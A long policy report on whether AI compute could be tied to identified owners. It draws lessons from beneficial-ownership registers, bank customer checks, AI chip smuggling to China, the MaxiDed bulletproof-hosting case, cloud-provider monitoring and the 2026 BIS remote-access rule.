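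### Registers of beneficial owners

Governments tightened the rules considerably over the next ten years. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary conference paper, reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 new emails. The share that drew an anonymous offer rose from 8.7% in the first round to 10.0%, and the share that drew a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds covered different firms, so the apparent decline in compliance may not reflect a real change, but there is no sign of improvement.

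The main reform of that decade was the public register of beneficial owners, which Britain and the European Union promoted. Owners had to declare themselves but did not have to prove anything. The British register accepted entries for a "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven", and a "Mr XXXXXX". The experiment recorded only what incorporation firms asked for, so it would have missed any benefit from the registers. Investigators can sometimes use even a false entry, for example to show that somebody lied.

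A jurisdiction's laws are a poor guide to how its sellers behave. Allred and colleagues found that the FATF's official grades for company transparency explained less than 4% of the variation in firms' behaviour. Findley and colleagues used an index covering a wider range of secrecy and money-laundering laws, which explained about 17% of the differences between jurisdictions. The most important outlier was the United States, where sellers were far laxer than the laws would suggest.

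The United States has since given up most of its register of company owners. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act at the start of 2021, and reporting began in January 2024, with tens of millions of companies and other entities required to name their owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies by an interim rule. In August 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already filed. Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners. The Act remains in force, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, opponents have asked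 the Supreme Court to hear the case, and a later administration could restore the reporting requirement.

The European Union has kept its ownership registers but closed them to the general public after its Court of Justice ruled on the privacy of the people listed. Under the new rules, due in every member state by 10 July 2026, authorities have direct access, banks and other regulated businesses can check their customers, and journalists, researchers and others can apply if they have a legitimate interest, according to Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers*. This resembles the confidential registry that Arbel and colleagues want for AI agents. Introduction has been slow. Italy's highest administrative court suspended the national register in 2024, and the new Italian access rules date from January 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Beneficial Ownership Register* (2026).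 From July 2027, some companies from outside the Union will also have to register, for instance when they buy property there, according to GGI Global Alliance's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (2026).

### Bank accounts

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and they are supposed to check risky ones more closely. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, tested whether they do. The researchers formed real shell companies and requested corporate accounts for them at all the world's internationally connected banks. Some of the companies looked corrupt, some suggested terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that the study covered 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms that set up companies and arrange accounts for them.

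Whether a company was risky or safe made little difference to whether the banks replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner. The amount of money the customer promised to bring also made little difference. A bank knowingly trading risk against profit would have responded to both. Findley and colleagues think it more likely that staff follow the same routine whoever writes to them.

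Senior officials have said much the same. Findley, Gullo and colleagues quote the FATF's president complaining in 2021 of a "tick-box approach" in which banks and supervisors check that forms are complete and ignore the real risks. In 2019 the FATF's executive secretary described a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks.

These results don't measure what share of criminal money the checks stop. Launderers who give up because of the checks never contact a bank, and those who get through have no reason to report it. Totals of confiscated money don't help much either, because nobody knows how much went undetected. The experiments show that banks are bad at telling risky customers from safe ones, but a crude rule that everybody must show a passport could still deter many criminals.

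It would also put off honest customers. In the incorporation experiment, the firms refused the harmless consultant (11.1%) slightly more often than the one who looked corrupt (8.4%). If banks are similarly undiscriminating, much of the inconvenience and exclusion falls on people who pose no danger. Businesses also face substantial costs, since the FATF's rules led to a large compliance industry, first in banking and later in other professions.

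### What carries over to compute

A SIM card or a company costs so little to create that people can quickly replace any that the authorities cancel. AI chips are harder to replace because few firms make them and each one is expensive. A $500 identity check would add 2% to the price of a $25,000 chip but would cost many times more than a SIM card, so a chip manufacturer could afford to check its direct customers far more thoroughly than a phone shop can. Large clusters are also hard to hide, though single servers are not. The failure of paper SIM registration is therefore weak evidence against a chip registry. Databases of handset serial numbers are a closer parallel because they record the device as well as the subscription. Comparitech found them to be compulsory in 24 countries.

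Remote use removes much of this advantage. Somebody who rents a chip never has to buy, house or power it, and can look for a careless supplier anywhere in the world, just as the fictitious consultants did. Whether any lax provider remains therefore matters much more than the average standard of checking. If one provider in ten skipped the identity check, a renter would need about ten attempts to find one. Better enforcement might reduce that to one in a hundred, but sending a hundred emails is easy, especially for an AI agent.

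A lax computing provider, however, has limited capacity. One incorporation firm can sell companies to every criminal who asks, whereas a provider with 1,000 chips can sell at most 8.76 million chip-hours a year. That would supply more than 8,000 of the criminal groups imagined earlier, but not the state-backed laboratory. On this comparison, identity checks would be much better at restricting large-scale training than at restricting the use of harmful agents.

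A chip registry would have almost the same weakness as company registers, because the registered owner of a chip will usually be a company. If someone sets up a shell company for $2,000 to buy an eight-chip server for $200,000, hiding adds 1% to the cost, and the registry's record of the company is accurate but doesn't show who is behind it. A registry that relied on existing company records would be particularly weak in the United States, where most companies no longer have to report who owns them to the federal government. The registry's operator would have to identify the people behind each buyer and ask for proof, which the British company register did not do.

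If staff follow routines, as the bank experiment suggests, a rule that tells compute providers to scrutinise "suspicious" customers will probably achieve little. Staff could apply a fixed rule without using judgement, such as requiring certified identification from anyone who rents more than a stated number of chip-hours, and a supervisor could audit it. The near-perfect records of some countries that regulate incorporation firms suggest that such duties can work when sellers risk losing their licences. A threshold would also exempt most small users without identity papers, a group that SIM registration shuts out. Like any exemption for small purchases, however, it would exempt most harmful agents too.

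Finally, a mandate may not last. The US Treasury exempted domestic companies from the American company register less than fifteen months after reporting began. A government that revives a company register can require every existing company to file again. A similar gap in a chip registry would be harder to fill, because chips sold in the meantime could have changed hands or left the country.

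## The black market in smuggled AI chips

The largest known illegal market in AI hardware supplies American-designed chips to buyers in China. The US Commerce Department has required a licence to send the most powerful chips there since October 2022, and it tightened the rule a year later. The trade is a test of whether governments can track expensive goods with serial numbers after the manufacturer has sold them to a named buyer, which an owner mandate would also require. The totals are estimates because smugglers hide their activity, and many of the largest cases are still allegations.

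### From a lawful sale to a Chinese data centre

Smuggling usually begins with a lawful purchase. A company in a country that is allowed to import the chips, often Malaysia or Singapore, orders servers under its own name from a manufacturer or distributor. It then passes them on to a dealer or customer in China, often through other intermediaries and with false labels. By the time anyone asks where the servers are, the first buyer may no longer exist. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on compute governance, describes this pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and says a shipment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

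*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes two likely smuggling routes. Small shipments go through shell companies that buy from resellers. Large ones go through real cloud providers that smugglers set up as fronts, which buy directly from server builders or chip makers and re-export some of the chips. A working data centre gives such a provider a plausible reason to order thousands of chips and a real facility to show visitors.

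Dealers can sell the chips openly once they are in China, because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of goods under American export control (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. A distributor quoted in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* compared the trade to a seafood market and said "There's no shortage." Some of the customers are public bodies. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

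### How many chips

CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but thought the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It used press reports to estimate how many front companies existed and how much each one ordered. It then repeated the calculation many times with different plausible values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, to produce a range of totals. The online listings provided a rough check. Where sellers stated their stock, the figures implied about 100,000 H100s in all, although CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

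Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, estimated how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two calculations. The first starts outside China, with a database of chips that prosecutors or journalists allege were diverted or have gone missing. Epoch reduced that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, and arrived at about 700,000.

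The table compares the two organisations' estimates with one by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology. The figures come from Epoch's comparison, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
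| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is detected. Suppose investigators know of 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If they detect 80% of the trade, the true total is 250,000, but if they detect 10%, it is two million. Epoch allowed for detection rates from 10% to 80%, with a median of about 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The number of dealers is nearly as uncertain. For 2025, Epoch allowed for 20 to 200 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

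Epoch's database also depends heavily on two cases. Of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in its list of alleged diversions, about 141,000 come from a prosecution of employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and about 111,000 from press reports on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. If the suspicions about Megaspeed proved wrong, the total would fall by about 40%. Epoch allowed for this by letting the number of chips Megaspeed diverted vary from zero to 50,000.

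The estimates overlap, but they are not independent. Epoch based its model of Chinese dealers on CNAS's work, and ChinaTalk's analyst started from CNAS's figure for 2024. Sources also repeat individual claims. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress cites interviews by The Information, a technology news site, with members of eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million. This appears to be the source of a later statement by a senator's office that reports had identified at least eight such networks.

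Customs statistics offer a check that does not rely on what dealers tell journalists. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs services sometimes classify or date the same shipment differently, so the gap does not prove that smugglers moved $3.2 billion of chips, but it is of the right order of magnitude. Searches for individual shipments find far less. C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, and considers that almost certainly an undercount.

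Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He testified under oath in a closed session of two House committees on 1 December 2026. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of them, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China but did not say specifically that they were Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The committees had not yet released a transcript. The estimates are compatible with a weaker form of Nvidia's position, that smuggling is small compared with its lawful sales. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute, though about a third of China's.

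### What the black-market price implies

Smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch, though the markup varies by order. In one reported case, about 2,000 chips with a total list price of roughly $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, 4,800 chips listed at $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of only 28%.

The premium puts a rough upper limit on how much enforcement costs smugglers. Under the formula from Becker and colleagues, a smuggler whose only extra expense was confiscation could cover the loss of one shipment in three by selling at one and a half times list price, or one in two by selling at twice list price. The real loss rate must be well below that, because the premium also pays for intermediaries, transport, the risk of prison and profit. Profits seem to be large. CNAS estimated that smugglers made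 about $140 million from three reported cases, more than double the $55 million annual enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

Even a doubled price adds little to a chip's hourly cost over its working life. If a $25,000 chip runs for 8,000 hours a year over four years, paying an extra $12,500 to $25,000 for it adds 39 to 78 cents to the cost of each hour. That increase would matter little to the criminal group in the earlier example, which would pay up to $10.45 for an hour that lawfully costs $2. CNAS also cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* headline that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. The comparison does not separate smuggled chips from lawful ones, but it gives little reason to think that enforcement had made compute prohibitively expensive.

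### Prosecutions

In the biggest American case, which remains unproven, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent servers on to China. Epoch notes that the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million of servers arrived there, in April and May 2025, although other passages imply that at least half of the total did.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that prosecutors valued at $390 million. More recently, American authorities arrested a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million of Nvidia chips, who could face 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. A smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, has already led to a plea deal. Based on that deal, Epoch counts 1,776 H100s that are believed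 to have reached China. The Justice and Commerce departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration.

Epoch observes that this kind of smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching one repeat offender exposes his earlier shipments. Prosecutors can use invoices and shipping records to reconstruct a trade in large servers, which would be impossible for most illegal goods. By then, however, the chips are already in use in China, and they can keep running even if the smuggler is convicted in California.

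### Megaspeed

As of early December 2026, no authority had publicly established that Megaspeed sent any chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and no charges against it had been reported. But it is the most closely watched case in the trade, and it shows how long a named, visible buyer can remain under suspicion without anyone establishing what happened to its chips.

Megaspeed emerged in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, set up a unit in Singapore, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The investigation alleged that Megaspeed had made chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. C4ADS found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

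Much of the suspicion about Megaspeed rests on roughly 50,000 chips that were unaccounted for. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion or more, and that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These chips may have been smuggled, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia had not counted.

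Chinese money in the business may also have a lawful explanation, since American rules until recently let Chinese firms rent restricted chips in other countries. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in South-East Asia. Reuters later reviewed internal documents showing that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. According to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, the documents do not show hardware reaching China and do not identify the end users of the computing power.

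The official investigation of Megaspeed has been slow. American authorities opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, according to a joint statement reported in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. American and Singaporean officials then inspected the company. Large shipments of Nvidia chips still reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, for another eight months, the *New York Times* reported. Nvidia argues that it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware. Another *New York Times* report said that Commerce stopped its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agents, but TNW had not independently verified this when it published *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia stepped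 in, NYT reports*. The Justice Department is now conducting a criminal inquiry.

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence for any item under American export control, and officials will refuse applications by default. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce did not say in the rule that a diversion had occurred. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and plans to challenge it, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

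Singapore's prime minister said the country is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke its laws, but has released the company's former chief executive after finding no basis for prosecution, according to The Standard's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*. Malaysia's trade ministry and customs are investigating whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Malaysia has required a permit for such exports since July 2025, and the ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Any re-export after that date would therefore have broken Malaysian law. In prepared testimony in December, Huang said that, to his knowledge,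 Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, according to Mint's *'Huang's national security credibility has taken a hit'*.

### Enforcement capacity and rewards for informants

BIS had a total budget of $191 million in mid-2025, and the White House had requested $313 million for 2026. CNAS reports that the bureau's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even though the bureau had taken on new controls on Russia and AI chips.

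Jurisdiction also limits enforcement, and more money would not change that. In HeadTopics' *PM Wong Warns Against Singapore-Washing Amid Nvidia Megaspeed Probe*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that Singapore can monitor chips installed on its territory but cannot see what happens to those its companies send elsewhere. The chips sent elsewhere often far outnumber those used locally, and some never physically enter the country. An American investigator tracing one server from a Singaporean invoice to a Malaysian warehouse needs help from two foreign governments, and from a third if the server has gone on to China.

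The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people to report illegal exports. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants would receive between 10% and 30% of the fines collected if their original information led to a successful case. The bill would also forbid employers to punish staff who lawfully report violations, and it would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. It went to the House of Representatives after the Senate vote.

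CNAS recommended paying informants who report chip smuggling, on the model of the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. CNAS thought that several of the smuggling cases documented in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million and earned an informant $20 million to $60 million.

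But a share of the fines collected is worth nothing if the guilty company has vanished or keeps its money in China. The scheme would therefore work better against people inside established firms with American assets, such as server makers and large distributors, than against short-lived shell companies. The 60-day deadline would add to the bureau's workload, so the bureau would need a bigger budget.

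### Chip smuggling as a guide to an owner mandate

Smuggled chips typically had a named first buyer. A registry that recorded only that buyer would have been accurate but would not have stopped the smuggling. The authorities did not know what happened to the chips after the sale, and even inspections have not reliably revealed it. Allen reports that smugglers who were warned of a visit have passed off other servers as the missing ones. An owner mandate would need checks, such as the location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act, that continue throughout a chip's life and do not depend on a label.

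In other respects the comparison probably makes a mandate look weaker than it would be. Buyers under a mandate could get chips by giving their names, while Chinese companies cannot get banned chips that way. Demand for smuggled chips also appears to depend on which chips are legally available. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier rules, and according to the *Financial Times* smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between then and July. The Commerce Department has since approved the sale of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which may reduce smuggling if the chips are delivered and are good enough.

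Chips smuggled into China are also safe once they arrive. Buyers there can put them in an ordinary data centre, connect them to the grid, hire technicians and resell the equipment later without fear of the local police. An anonymous buyer in a country that enforced the mandate could do none of this safely, and would also lack the money of a large technology company. The smuggling record is therefore poor evidence that private buyers without a government's tolerance could assemble thousands of illegal chips, though they could more easily acquire the single server that a harmful agent needs.

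The parallel becomes much closer if a large country stays outside the mandate. Chips could then flow there as they now flow to China, and people elsewhere could use them over the internet. Few of the chips would need to be available to strangers. One per cent of Epoch's median estimate, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, would supply about 53 million chip-hours a year. That is enough for 53,000 criminal groups to use 1,000 hours each, the amount assumed in the earlier example.

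## Renting computing anonymously, and identity checks at cloud providers

Renting a chip to run an agent for a few weeks is cheaper than buying a smuggled one. Renting costs a few dollars an hour, leaves the user with no hardware for the police to find, and works from almost any country. People who want to rent without giving their own name can use stolen accounts, marketplaces that pool other people's machines, or hosting firms that knowingly serve criminals. Good figures exist mainly for criminal hosting, because the police once seized a large host's financial records.

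### Pooled machines and stolen accounts

A compute marketplace works much like a holiday-letting site. Someone with a spare graphics card lists it at an hourly price, and a customer rents it. The marketplace's software starts the customer's program, counts the hours and passes on the payment. Some marketplaces take cryptocurrency, so they never see a bank card in the customer's name. Paying this way does not by itself make the customer anonymous, because most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every payment, and the exchange that sold the coins may well have checked the customer's passport.

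There seems to be no independent count of the hours that marketplaces sell to unidentified customers. Listed capacity is a poor substitute because many listed machines stand idle and many customers are ordinary firms looking for a low price. As an illustration, if marketplaces listed 20,000 chips, a third were busy at any time, and a fifth of the busy hours went to unidentified customers, those customers would use about 12 million chip-hours a year, enough for 12,000 of the criminal groups in the earlier examples. Any of the three assumptions could be several times too high or too low. The machines are scattered and often have slow connections between them, so they are far better suited to running small models than to training large ones.

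Stolen accounts are even harder to count. A thief who obtains the password to a cloud account, or the secret key that a program uses to call a hosted model, can run up charges until the victim or the provider notices. Others open accounts under false names and don't pay, which leaves the provider with the loss. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Nebraska man with obtaining more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud companies in this way and using it to mine almost $1 million of cryptocurrency. He later pleaded guilty. He earned less than 30 cents for each dollar of computing, so the scheme made sense only because he did not intend to pay. One case is not enough to estimate the total, but it suggests that some of this demand is for free computing rather than for anonymity.

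### A criminal host seen from the inside

In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a hosting company registered in Dominica. They arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator, and seized servers containing more than seven years of orders and payments. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) used these records to reconstruct the business. The records agreed with a wiretap of over two years, but only 17 of 31 payments in a ten-day sample matched data from the payment company.

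MaxiDed sold *bulletproof hosting*, in which a provider knows that customers are breaking the law and helps them stay online. It ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers belonging to ordinary hosting companies. MaxiDed had no network of its own and kept 20% of each sale. Customers dealt only with MaxiDed and did not know the merchants existed. Each offer listed the kinds of abuse it allowed, from copyright infringement to scanning the internet.

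When a customer paid in advance for a month, the merchant rented a server from a legitimate company and the customer got access through MaxiDed. The company had dealt with the merchant, or perhaps a reseller, and had no record of who was using its machine. The servers came from 394 such companies. Noroozian and colleagues sampled ten servers at each of 22 reputable ones and looked up their internet addresses in the public registration records. Only 24% of the records showed that the company had passed the address on to anyone else, and none mentioned MaxiDed.

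The business was smaller than its reputation suggested. From 2011 to 2018 it took in $3.4 million from 6,782 paying customers, or about $500 each, and it never had more than 1,620 servers running at once. About two-thirds of the customers bought at least one server on which abuse was permitted. Profit over the whole period was about $280,000 before wages and office costs, and a 9% increase in recorded costs would have eliminated it. The company lost money in 2017 and in the first months of 2018.

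MaxiDed may have been worth more to its owners than those accounts show. The owners also used it to supply servers to an illegal file-sharing site, which made about $4.4 million and left a bill of nearly $400,000 unpaid. A host with such a sister business could keep running at a loss, so higher costs would not necessarily have forced MaxiDed to close.

Its prices offer a rare check on the illustrative 50% premium assumed earlier for an illegal chip-hour. The median dedicated server cost $146 a month with permission for abuse and $95 without, a markup of 54%. The markup for virtual servers, which are shares of a machine, was 40%. The 50% guess was therefore reasonable for ordinary abuse, but servers in the riskiest category cost about three and a half times as much as those that allowed no abuse.

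Customers bore the risk of losing a server, since they paid in advance and got no refund. Depending on the type of abuse, between 15% and 23% of the servers that allowed it went offline early after complaints. Customers with the riskiest uses limited their losses by renting for about a month at a time. In that group, 19% of servers closed early, and the typical loss was six days of rental. Across all servers in the group, the expected loss was roughly 4% of the prepayment, less than half the 10% risk assumed in the earlier example.

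Merchants listed 14,931 offers that allowed abuse, and customers bought only about one in five of them. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that demand, rather than supply, limited the market. An ownership mandate would probably increase demand, and this evidence suggests that sellers of ordinary servers could meet much of it without raising prices.

The study found few weak points that the authorities could have attacked. Two merchants provided 89% of the offers that allowed abuse, but outsiders would have found it very hard to identify them. Fifteen hosting companies supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers that customers bought, but the merchants had hundreds of other suppliers. Payments were vulnerable for several years. PayPal became much harder for MaxiDed to use during 2015, and the company gave it up in early 2018. By then bitcoin had brought in $1.3 million, compared with $1.5 million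 through WebMoney, its largest payment service. The remaining options were to raise the company's costs or close the marketplace, but its merchants could have moved to another one.

MaxiDed was only one firm, and it got caught. Its records end before today's AI agents arrived, and it rented out ordinary servers rather than clusters of AI chips. An ordinary server is enough for an agent that relies on a model hosted elsewhere. A customer who wanted to run a large model themselves would need hardware worth perhaps a thousand times MaxiDed's monthly rent, and a legitimate company renting out that hardware would have more reason to find out who was using it.

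### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows which account is renting, how it pays, and usually which network addresses it logs in from. It also bills by the number of chips and hours, so it knows those too. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can use such non-confidential information to work out how much computing a customer is doing and roughly what kind. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. When a company runs a finished model for the public, the load rises and falls with the number of users, and each copy needs only a few chips. A provider can therefore often tell these uses apart without reading the customer's data.

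A cloud provider cannot easily infer what a customer is using its servers for, because a customer-service agent and a romance-scam agent may run the same model for the same number of hours. The provider also cannot tell from usage records that an account holder is a nominee, or that a small firm renting 50 servers is reselling them to strangers, as MaxiDed's merchants did.

The paper proposes that cloud providers take on four duties. As *securers*, they would protect customers' models from theft. As *record keepers*, they would keep information about customers and their usage that could help policymakers. As *verifiers*, they could check what a customer tells regulators, such as that it is not training a large model, against its pattern of use. As *enforcers*, they could suspend the accounts of customers who break the rules. Some of these duties would need new law, and according to the paper,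 international adoption will be key to making the scheme work.

This is a good plan for large training runs, which are hard to hide. For a harmful agent that needs only one machine, only the records would be much use, and only after someone complained. Monitoring small accounts more closely might catch more of these agents, but the provider would have to look at what customers are doing, and the paper describes balancing confidentiality against risk as a critical challenge.

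### From identity checks to remote-access rules

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the 2023 order on AI. The identity checks were based on the other, a 2021 order on the abuse of American cloud services.

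Even if finalized, the rule would have fallen well short of an ownership mandate. It applied to foreign customers, so it would have largely missed an American fraudster renting from an American company. But providers would have had to determine which customers were foreign, and to do that seriously they would have had to check everyone.

Export controls covered the sale of chips to Chinese companies but did not clearly cover renting them chips located elsewhere. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule left unclear whether this included a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and rented them to a Chinese company, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Earlier official advice had treated renting out computing as a service outside export controls, according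 to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In May 2025 BIS, the department's export-control bureau, partly addressed this gap by warning that supplying cloud providers that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a broader rule on 15 November 2026. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public comments on it. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

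The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the coverage more broadly, including bodies that individuals in those countries own or control. The rule exempts the commercial recommendation systems used by online shops and social media.

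"Large" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, an official measure of chip speed. About 750 H100s together reach that total, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running all year, they would provide 6.6 million chip-hours, so the state-backed laboratory in the earlier example, which needed ten million in a year, would exceed the limit if it used a single data centre. A Chinese start-up renting 20 chips would be far below the limit, although its chips might count towards the data centre's total.

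The limit applies to a single site or to "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to share work and resources as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies how sites are added together as a key issue for industry comment. It is also unclear how the definition would apply to a marketplace that pools thousands of separately owned machines.

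The rule also covers chips that have already left the factory. A data centre in Thailand that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. New shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

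The rule's checks on customers may be its most important part for anonymous compute. A chip supplier is expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre identifies its customers and whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that access through an intermediary also counts. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping. A provider that collects no information about its customers could therefore find it hard to buy more advanced chips.

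That gives American officials influence over foreign providers that a US identity-check law could not reach. The influence is weaker over a provider that already has all the chips it wants, and it disappears if the provider can buy smuggled ones. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department also promises to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and threatens them with measures such as import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

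Still, the rule concerns only where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, not who is responsible for a computation. A Dutch fraudster who truthfully gave his nationality would pass. The Megaspeed affair also suggests that establishing who ultimately owns a large customer can take years.

The rule is also open to legal challenge. BIS maintains that the 2023 restriction already covered renting, which would make unlawful some past deals that the industry had thought were permitted. But BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export-control law to remote use, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. On 18 November 2026, WilmerHale still described the bill as proposed. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A court that found current law insufficient could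 strike down the licence requirement for renting but leave the controls on shipping chips in place.

### Tracing an agent to an account

Identity checks happen before any harm occurs, while Chocron and colleagues offer a way to trace harm back to its source afterwards, at least when the agent uses a hosted model. Many serious cases involve such agents. The paper cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Capable attackers evidently think the best models are worth the risk of using a company's service.

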